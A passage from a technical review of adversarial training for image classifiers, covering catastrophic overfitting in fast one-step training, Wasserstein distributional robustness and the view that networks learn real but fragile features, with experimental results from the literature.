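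A network trained with FGSM classified FGSM-altered images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the alteration can carry information about that label. For example, if FGSM always brightened the top left corner of cat pictures and darkened it in dog pictures, a network could classify the pictures from that corner alone. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking, and believe it happens because a one-step alteration is simple and predictable enough for a network to recognise. The effect disappeared when they used an attack that doesn't use the correct label, or one that takes several steps.

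They recommend replacing the correct label in the attack with the network's own top prediction. This makes one-step test scores less misleading but does not make the network robust to iterative attacks. The network in the table trained without leaked labels, and its accuracy still fell to 1.5%.

The explanation for label leaking is also disputed. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not use the correct label. It also reports slightly negative correlations between loss gradients at small ε, and suggests that the FGSM step sometimes lowers the loss it should raise, which would make a misleading gradient the main problem.

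Whether FGSM training works also depends on the size of ε. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at large ε gave no robustness to PGD and poor accuracy on clean images. At small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear around each image that FGSM and PGD find similar alterations, and FGSM training works reasonably well.

### The degenerate minimum and ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to the objective itself. One-step training minimises the average of

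L(θ, x + δ(θ), y)

where δ(θ) is the alteration that the one-step attack computes from the current weights. A network can make this loss small by withstanding every allowed alteration. It can also do so by having a loss surface that curves sharply near each image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the attack produces something harmless. Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum. They compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way that its designer did not intend.

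The ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues showed the expected signs. On an ordinary network of the same design, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative alterations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger after adversarial training, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the loss had not simply become flat.

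Transfer attacks exposed the weakness. A one-step attack with full access to the adversarially trained network caused an error rate of 26.6%, but the same attack computed on a different, ordinary network caused 36.3%. Tramèr and colleagues also built a stronger one-step attack that makes a small random change to the image before computing the gradient, which moves the image out of the region where the loss curves sharply.

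Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples computed on other, already trained networks to the training data. The weights of those networks are fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken these examples by distorting its own gradient. They prove a bound on the error under future black-box attacks, if those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. One of their networks won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which the attackers had only black-box access.

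The proof does not cover white-box attacks, which still succeed against the method. Mądry and colleagues report that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that the randomised one-step attack also gets past the defence, and that ensemble training converges more slowly and is slightly less accurate than the standard method.

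### Fast adversarial training

By 2020, most researchers had dismissed one-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it with a small change. They start from a random point in the perturbation set, take one FGSM step of size α, and project the result back into the set. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

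| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues confirmed the robustness on MNIST by checking small networks exactly. At ε = 0.1, they verified that the network was robust on 96.8% of test images after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

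They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD code on the same hardware. The one-step attack accounts for only a small part of that difference. With a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network becomes moderately robust over many epochs (passes through the training data), then loses all resistance to PGD within one or two. The collapse occurs on the training images themselves, which distinguishes it from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines gradually. Wong and colleagues could detect the collapse by running five-step PGD on a single training batch and stop training when accuracy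 plunged, but stopping early greatly reduced clean accuracy.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), a network trained with FGSM lost all its accuracy under PGD around epoch 23, falling from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so the one-step attack had been nearly as good as the iterative one.

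They explain the collapse by a loss of local linearity. FGSM finds the worst alteration exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere in the perturbation set. To measure how nearly this holds, they define gradient alignment as

E[ cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

where η is a random point in the set. The value is 1 for a loss that is linear throughout the set, and near 0 when the gradients at nearby points are almost perpendicular. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse.

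A network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, so the cause was clear in this network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find a comparable filter in deep networks.

The same paper overturned the first explanation for why random starts help. Wong and colleagues had suggested that FGSM without a random start trains on too narrow a range of alterations, because it moves every pixel by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to alterations that also move every pixel by the full ε. The restricted training reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so a wider range of alterations was not essential.

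Random starts do make the alterations smaller on average. For an image with d numbers, the expected squared length is

d · (ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 10/255, FGSM with a random start is equivalent to moving every pixel value by about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so the random start and the smaller step both delay the collapse in robust accuracy, but neither prevents it at larger ε. With a random start, robust accuracy was 0% at ε = 10/255.

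Their fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255. But training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM, because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, and this uses up most of the time saved by the one-step attack. GradAlign did not stop the slow decline from robust overfitting, which supports treating collapse and robust overfitting as separate failures.

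### Recent repairs

Many later fixes required less computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) suggests that adding noise to the training images may be enough without an explicit alignment penalty. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods on the same network and data, with three runs each. N-FGSM starts from noise larger than ε. LIET, which Pan co-developed in 2025, removes label information during training.

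| CIFAR-10 training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |

Plain FGSM training scores above zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images during training. The best fixes let one-step training match the robustness of PGD training in well under half the time, but not exceed it by much. With either method, clean accuracy remains about 30 points higher than adversarial accuracy.

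Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. Across one interval, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights stayed at 44–46% under PGD. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so minimizing that loss would do little to reverse the change. This fits the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described, though Pan adds that the collapsed network did not have a better training loss.

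Pan's repair resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. A one-step method that collapsed in half its runs without the repair had no collapses with it and reached 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy. The evidence is thin, because there were only four runs with the repair and the reset triggered in just one of them. Zero collapses in four runs is statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The repair also fails for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

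Researchers still disagree about why the drift begins. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give a particular answer. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it to the network's loss of features shared by several classes. That paper's measure of these features falls sharply during the collapse, but the timing alone cannot show which causes which.

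### Alternating updates that never settle

Adversarial training may not converge even when the attack is exact. In the non-convergence proof by Balcan and colleagues, the attacker uses the true worst-case alteration in every round, and training still cycles.

Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, and the attacker can change it by up to ε = 0.02. A linear classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker then lowers it by 0.02 in positive examples, which moves their average to −0.01, and does the reverse in negative examples. The best classifier for the altered data gives the feature a negative weight, so the attacker switches direction and moves the positive average to 0.03. The classifier's weight becomes positive again, and the cycle repeats. At the equilibrium, the attacker moves both averages to zero, which makes the feature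 useless, and the classifier gives it zero weight.

The proof assumes two classes with mirror-image averages, features that are independent given the label, and many of these fragile features. It also assumes that the classifier fits the altered data perfectly before each new attack. In a simulation with 2,000 features, alternating training gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Putting the formula for the worst case directly into the loss gave 70% for both, as expected, since the one robust feature was correct 70% of the time.

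The assumption of a perfect fit matters most in practice. On MNIST images of 0s and 1s, Balcan and colleagues varied the number of weight updates between attacks. With one update, alternating training was about as robust as the direct method. A second update lowered its robust accuracy by about 10 points, and a third by almost 20. Standard PGD training largely avoids this problem because it computes a new attack after every update. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also notes that equilibrium analyses of adversarial training rely on toy models, but it attributes robust overfitting to a similar process.

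Standard adversarial training produces a deterministic network, but an equilibrium between classifier and attacker may involve a randomised classifier. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both sides can randomise, and suggests that randomised classifiers could be substantially more robust.

### Wrong directions and mismatched losses

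In the counterexample by Latorre and colleagues, a weight update raises the worst-case loss because several alterations tie for the maximum. Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties can have the same effect. A weight update has a finite size, so it may push the loss on an alteration that wasn't used to compute the update above the previous maximum.

Mądry and colleagues observed a steady fall in training loss, which suggests that this problem does not usually prevent PGD training from working. In one-step training, a falling loss would be poor evidence of success, because the loss can also fall when the attack stops working. It is better evidence for PGD, because the resulting networks also withstood attacks with many more steps and restarts.

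Robey and colleagues object to giving the attacker and defender the same loss. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error rate, so the defender can limit errors by minimizing it. But an attacker who maximizes it may raise the bound without causing more errors. This argument doesn't depend on any assumptions about the data or the network.

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker should instead maximise the amount by which some wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's score, while the defender continues to minimise cross-entropy on the result. The attacker can run a separate attack for each wrong label, nine per image on CIFAR-10, and keep the most successful one. The change matters more for testing than for training. Attacks based on score differences find many errors that cross-entropy attacks miss, but training with them reportedly gives robustness comparable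 to that of standard adversarial training, so the mismatch between losses probably explains little of the remaining gap.

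## Treating an attack as a shift of the whole data distribution

Flaws in the training procedure explain some lost robustness but leave most of the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy unexplained. Most other explanations concern the data, and researchers often phrase them in terms of distributions, saying that an attack "shifts" the data or that adversarial examples "come from a different distribution". These phrases can refer to the altered images one attack produces against one network, to every distribution an attacker could reach within some limit, or to a distribution of alterations around a single image.

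These all differ from distribution shift in the standard setting, which *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes as training on data from one fixed domain and testing on data from another. For example, a classifier might be trained on photographs and tested on paintings. The paintings don't depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker computes adversarial examples from the network under attack.

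### The induced distribution

*On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) defines the distribution that an attack induces. For an image x with label y drawn from the data distribution D, an attack on a network with weights θ changes the image to A_θ(x, y) and keeps the label. The induced distribution is the distribution of the pairs (A_θ(x, y), y).

The distribution of attacked images depends on the network's weights, so PGD training produces a new one at every update. It also depends on ε, the number of attack steps and the loss that the attacker maximises. CIFAR-10 therefore has no single "adversarial distribution". This is why Mądry and colleagues' network was far more accurate on images that PGD had altered to attack another network than on images altered to attack the network itself.

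A network's accuracy under an attack is its ordinary accuracy on the distribution that the attack induces for that network. Each weight update in PGD training is an ordinary training step on a sample from the distribution induced for the current weights.

Tian and Mao measured how much harder the induced distribution becomes to learn as training goes on. They saved a network at several checkpoints during PGD training and used each saved version to alter all the training and test images. For each checkpoint, they then trained a fresh network on the altered training images, with no further attacks, and tested it on the altered test images. The fresh networks' test error rose from 3.6% for checkpoint 80 to 23.89% for checkpoint 120 on CIFAR-10, and from 19% to 48.99% on CIFAR-100. The original images and ε stayed the same, so the change in the attacked network alone made the altered data much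 harder to learn from.

Nobody attacked the fresh network, so the low error at checkpoint 80 does not mean that the network was robust. The rise in error coincided with robust overfitting, and on MNIST neither occurred. Stronger weight decay reduced both. These results are good evidence that the two are linked, but they do not establish which one causes the other.

### Wasserstein distance

The induced distribution describes one attack. Describing everything an attacker could do requires a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

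Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of sand. A transport plan specifies how much sand to move from each place to each other place, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one pile into the other. With image data, each place is an image, and the length of a move is the size of the alteration. For an order p of at least 1,

W_p(D, Q) = ( smallest possible average of d(z, z′)^p )^(1/p)

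where d(z, z′) is the length of a move from z to z′, and the average is over all the sand in the plan. A larger p gives long moves more weight. In the limit, W∞, only the longest move counts.

Suppose half the sand is at 0 and half at 1, and the target has half at 0.1 and half at 1.3. The optimal plan moves the first half by 0.1 and the second half by 0.3. W₁ is the average distance, 0.2. W₂ is the square root of the average squared distance, √0.05, or about 0.22. W∞ is the largest distance, 0.3.

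An attacker must not be able to succeed by relabelling a cat as a dog. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) rules this out by giving any change of label an infinite transport cost, and other work on classifiers does the same.

Other common measures, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, are poorly suited to this purpose because they compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same point and ignore how close different points are. If an attacker changes every image in a sample by a tiny amount, the new sample gives positive probability to images that had none before, so the divergence is infinite even though the Wasserstein distance is tiny. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds close links between Wasserstein sets and standard adversarial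 training, but no comparably strong theoretical connection for sets based on divergences.

### Why the two descriptions agree

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the weights that give the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in some set. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, showed that standard adversarial training is a special case. If the set contains every distribution Q within W∞ distance ε of the data, then

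max_(Q: W∞(D,Q) ≤ ε) E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ] = E_D[ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The right-hand side is the robust risk from the min-max formula. The proof shows that neither side can exceed the other.

1. For each image, take the worst alteration of size at most ε. Applying these alterations to all of D gives a new distribution whose expected loss is exactly the right-hand side. No image has moved by more than ε, so this distribution is in the set, and the left-hand side is at least as large as the right.
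2. Now take any Q in the set. Some transport plan matches each image from D with an image from Q that has the same label and is at most ε away. The loss on the second image cannot exceed the worst loss within ε of the first. Averaging over all the matched pairs shows that the left-hand side is at most as large as the right.

The first step assumes that a worst alteration exists. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the result for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, which covers cross-entropy on ordinary networks and a count of errors. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) point out that the robust risk can be undefined for very irregular decision regions, and that some earlier proofs were incorrect because they neglected such details. They give conditions under which the competing definitions of adversarial risk agree.

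The equation holds for any data distribution and any network that meets these mild conditions, so calling an attack a distribution shift does not explain why the network fails. The equation would hold whether the network relied on fragile features or had too small a training sample.

The equation also does not specify where adversarial examples lie. Tian and Mao distinguish an "in-distribution view", in which these examples are possible but improbable natural inputs, from an "out-of-distribution view", in which they lie off the data manifold. The set of distributions within ε can include both kinds. The claim that clean and adversarial images form two separate domains is stronger and needs its own evidence.

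### One budget for all inputs

The distributional description permits attacks that the pointwise one does not. With a finite p, the limit applies to the average move:

(1/n) · Σᵢ d(xᵢ, xᵢ′)^p ≤ ε^p

An attacker can now move some images by more than ε if it moves others by less. Every pointwise attack also meets this limit, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as it is for pointwise attacks.

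For example, two correctly classified inputs, A and B, might lie 0.14 and 0.30 from the decision boundary, with ε = 0.1. A pointwise attacker can move each input by at most 0.1, so neither crosses the boundary. Under a W₂ limit, the squares of the two moves can add up to at most 0.02. An attacker who moves only A can move it by √0.02, or about 0.141, which takes it across the boundary and lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. Moving B would not help the attacker, because B can't reach the boundary even if A stays in place.

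The best allocation depends on the inputs' distances from the boundary. If A were at 0.05 and B at 0.13, a pointwise attacker could push only A across the boundary. An attacker with a shared budget could push both across, because 0.05² + 0.13² = 0.0194 is within the budget, and would use most of it on B.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, built such an attack and ran it on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and 45.46% under their W₂ attack with the same ε. The attack worked only with a suitable loss. With one of AutoAttack's losses, accuracy was still 79.00%, because the attack could increase that loss by pushing already misclassified images further from the boundary, which doesn't lower accuracy. The successful version leaves those images unchanged.

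Few real attackers face a budget shared across images, since someone who wants to get one altered image past a filter gains nothing by leaving the others unaltered. The shared budget is better justified by its use for unseen data. If the true distribution lies within ε₁ of the training sample, then a low worst-case loss within ε₁ + ε₂ of the sample guarantees a low worst-case loss for attacks of size ε₂ on the true distribution. Staib and Jegelka give this as a reason to hope for better robustness on test images.

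The guarantee is weak for images. Bai and colleagues cite a general bound on the distance between a sample of N points and the distribution it was drawn from. This bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where n is the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so going from one image to 50,000 lowers the bound by less than 0.4%. Better rates exist but require further assumptions.

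Early experiments were also discouraging. Staib and Jegelka trained MNIST networks against W₂ attackers and tested them with iterated FGSM. Their multi-step method did about as well as training with plain FGSM, and training with the iterated pointwise attack did best. They suggest that their algorithm may not have reached the optimum, or that training against the stronger W₂ attacker may increase pointwise loss in exchange for robustness to that attacker.

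### Charging the attacker for each move

A limit on the average is awkward to enforce during training, because the right alteration for one image depends on all the others. Sinha and colleagues replace the limit with a price. The attacker may move an image any distance, but pays γ times a cost c, typically the squared distance. For an original example z₀, training minimises the average of

φ_γ(θ; z₀) = max_z [ L(θ; z) − γ · c(z, z₀) ]

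The attacker can now choose how to move each image separately, but the penalty for moving a given distance is the same for every image, so the attacker moves an image further when doing so raises the loss more.

A large penalty γ also makes the inner maximisation easy. Suppose that moving an image a distance d in some direction raises the loss by gd + kd²/2, where g is the slope and k the curvature, and incurs a penalty of γd²/2. The increase in loss minus the penalty is gd − (γ − k)d²/2. If γ is greater than k, this is a parabola with a single peak at d = g/(γ − k), which gradient ascent will find, but if γ is smaller than k, there is no peak. Sinha and colleagues prove the general version for smooth losses, so a large enough penalty rules out the poor local maxima that can trap PGD.

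The price also provides a certificate. By the definition of φ_γ, the loss on any altered example z is at most φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γ · c(z, z₀). If the average cost of an attack is at most ρ, then

average loss under attack ≤ average of φ_γ + γρ

This holds for any γ and ρ, and for attacks that nobody has tried. Sinha and colleagues extend it from the training sample to the true distribution by adding an error term that shrinks as the sample grows.

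The certificate has serious limits. It bounds the average loss, not the error rate. Finding the true maximum requires a smooth network, which rules out ReLU units, and a penalty large enough to keep the alterations small. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the error term may be too large for security-critical use, and omit it from their plots. On MNIST, their method matched or beat PGD training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

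### The unified Wasserstein framework

In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) object that the method of Sinha and colleagues fixes the penalty for altering an image, so, like PGD training, it uses no information about the rest of the data. Bui and colleagues instead adjust the penalty during training. They lower it when the average alteration is smaller than ε, so that the attacker moves images further, and raise it when the average is larger.

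Bui and colleagues' framework includes several standard methods as special cases. If moves beyond ε carry an infinite penalty, the penalty on shorter moves can fall to zero, leaving the usual pointwise problem. By changing the loss, they then recover PGD training, TRADES and MART. TRADES penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and altered images, and MART also takes the network's confidence into account. In practice, they replace the infinite penalty with one that rises steeply beyond ε, so ε becomes a soft limit.

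The gains on a large CIFAR-10 network were small. The third method in the table, AWP, also perturbs the weights during training.

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy, standard | AutoAttack accuracy, distributional |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.12% | 52.98% |
| TRADES | 53.82% | 54.45% |
| AWP | 53.91% | 54.40% |

Part of the gain could come from training on larger alterations, since 78% of pixel changes slightly exceeded ε by the end of training. Bui and colleagues tested this on a smaller network by running ordinary PGD training with a larger ε. Averaged over several attack sizes, this raised accuracy by 0.75 points at best, compared with 3.08 points for their method. The larger alterations therefore explain only a small part of that improvement.

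Training for robustness to a shared budget can also reduce pointwise robustness. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) trained five RobustBench networks for up to 20 more epochs against W₂ attacks. Accuracy under those attacks rose by 1.15 to 9.66 points, while clean accuracy fell for all five networks. Accuracy under pointwise PGD rose by two to three points for two networks and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three. Those three had originally been trained on extra data, but the additional epochs used only the standard CIFAR-10 images, which may explain the drop.

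### Learning a distribution of perturbations around each input

Adversarial distributional training uses "distribution" in yet another sense. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, leave the data distribution alone and give each image xᵢ its own distribution pᵢ over the allowed alterations. They explicitly distinguish this from distributionally robust optimisation. Training solves

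min_θ (1/n) · Σᵢ max_(pᵢ) [ E_(δ∼pᵢ) L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) + λ · H(pᵢ) ]

H is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets its weight. An average can never exceed the maximum, so without the entropy term the attacker would put all the probability on the single worst alteration, and the method would be ordinary adversarial training.

Suppose an attacker has only two alterations available, with losses of 2.0 and 1.9. With λ = 0, the attacker always chooses the first. With λ = 0.1, the attacker does best by choosing each with a probability proportional to e^(loss/λ), about 73% and 27%, so the network trains against both. Spreading the probability this way is a plausible response to the counterexample by Latorre and colleagues, in which two alterations are equally damaging.

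In the main version, Dong and colleagues draw random numbers from a normal distribution, squash them into the range −1 to 1 and multiply by ε. They adjust the distribution's mean and spread for each image over seven gradient steps, with five samples per step, so the attack takes about five times as long as PGD. Two faster versions train a second network to produce the alterations.

On CIFAR-10, the main version reached 50.56% robust accuracy, compared with 48.26% for PGD training, with almost no change in clean accuracy. An image counted toward robust accuracy only if the model classified it correctly under all six white-box attacks in the test. The gain in robust accuracy was 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

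These scores were not measured with AutoAttack, and the advantage shrank against a better baseline. When Dong and colleagues adopted the early stopping and weight decay that Rice and colleagues had used to improve PGD training, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 54.20% for PGD training and 55.01% for the main version. The two faster versions gained less than half a point. Better tuning of ordinary PGD training had therefore achieved most of the original improvement, and the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD narrowed only from 32.2 to 31.5 points.

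## The view that classifiers learn real but fragile features of the data

Describing an attack as a shift in the data distribution doesn't explain why such a small shift reduces accuracy so much. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that image datasets contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the label, on new images as well as training images. Ordinary training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label, so networks learn these too. An attacker can reverse many of them with a change to the image that is too small to notice.

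If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a model trained only for clean accuracy would be vulnerable to adversarial examples even if it had none of the flaws that researchers had mostly blamed for them. Those flaws, which a better model might not have, were thought to come from overfitting or from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

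E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0

This means that f tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed alteration of each image:

E[ min_(δ∈Δ) y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where γ > 0

A non-robust feature is one that is useful on natural images but loses or reverses its correlation with the label under attack.

Suppose two numbers in an image predict its class, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The number x₁ is 0.5 in the positive class and −0.5 in the negative class, except that 10% of images have the wrong sign. x₂ is always 0.02 in the positive class and −0.02 in the negative class. Scaling both to variance 1 gives the features 2x₁ and 50x₂.

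| Feature | Correlation with the label | Correlation after the worst alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 50x₂ | 1.0 | −4.0 |

A classifier trained for clean accuracy does best by relying on x₂, which always predicts the correct class on clean images. But an attacker can change x₂ from 0.02 to −0.08, which makes it predict the wrong class in every image. Adversarial training therefore pushes the classifier towards x₁.

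Ilyas and colleagues also calculated how adversarial training changes a classifier's weights in a simple model loosely based on earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, one centred at μ and the other at −μ, with variance σᵢ² in direction i. The best ordinary classifier gives direction i the weight μᵢ/σᵢ², so a tiny but consistent difference between the classes can receive a large weight. For example, a direction with mean 1 and variance 1 gets a weight of 1, while a direction with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01 gets a weight of 10.

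Against an ℓ2 attacker, adversarial training learns the same means but replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ is smaller for a stronger attacker. With λ = 10, the two variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights 0.84 and 0.73. The fragile direction had ten times the weight of the other and now has slightly less. The formula holds for small ε and for a slightly relaxed version of the min-max problem.

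### The robustified dataset

Nobody can list the features of real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
3. Change the second image over 1,000 gradient steps until the network's last layer before the output gives nearly the same numbers for it as for x.
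4. Give the changed image the label of x and put it in a new training set.
5. Train a fresh network on the new set in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

Because the procedure starts from a random image, any feature that the robust network ignores should be unrelated to the new label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

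| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images gave an ordinarily trained network substantial robustness at ε = 0.25. The result held when the new network had a different architecture from the one in step 1, and the accuracy levelled off as the number of PGD steps rose to 2,500. Neither ordinary training nor a particular architecture therefore inevitably makes a network vulnerable. But the data may not be the only cause, and the method cannot replace adversarial training because it starts from an adversarially trained network.

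The new network was also much less robust than its source. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the shortfall partly to poor generalisation and partly to a mismatch between robustified and natural images. At ε = 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.3% on the robustified training images, 62.5% on robustified test images and 48.3% on the original test images.

Later tests with ℓ∞ attacks found less robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, measured 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found 2.0% at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They conclude that robustified images still contain non-robust features. This is plausible, since the procedure matches the features that the robust network uses but does not directly control the others.

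### The relabelled dataset

The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify natural images:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class that is either random or always the next class in the list.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, to make the network predict the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
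5. Train a fresh network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
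|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either dataset. The next-class version is the stricter test. Deer follows cat in CIFAR-10's order of classes, so every altered cat picture has the label "deer", and a network that learned from visible shapes would call a new cat a deer. Instead, the network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the next class for only 16.2%.

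When Ilyas and colleagues instead altered the images to fool an adversarially trained network, the result reversed. The new network labeled 5.8% of test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. Small perturbations designed to fool a robust network evidently carry few patterns that predict the label on natural images.

The experiment shows that standard PGD perturbations contain information about the target class that is valid for natural images. If they exploited only the quirks of one network, a second network would have learned nothing useful from them. But it does not show that every adversarial example works this way, or how much of an ordinary network's 95% accuracy depends on such patterns. The patterns may also be common outside everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images and notes that they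 generally look like noise when isolated.

### Why attacks transfer

Szegedy and colleagues observed that adversarial examples can transfer between networks trained on different images. Shared features offer a simple explanation. If a fragile pattern belongs to the data distribution, both networks are likely to learn it, and a perturbation that reverses it will mislead both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the next-class dataset, which they had built by attacking a ResNet-50. An architecture that learns well from this dataset should tend to pick up the same fragile features as the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks more often when their architecture had reached higher test accuracy after training on the next-class dataset. Five architectures is a small sample, but the pattern also held when an attack counted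 as successful only if the ordinarily trained network predicted the target class.

### The Distill discussion

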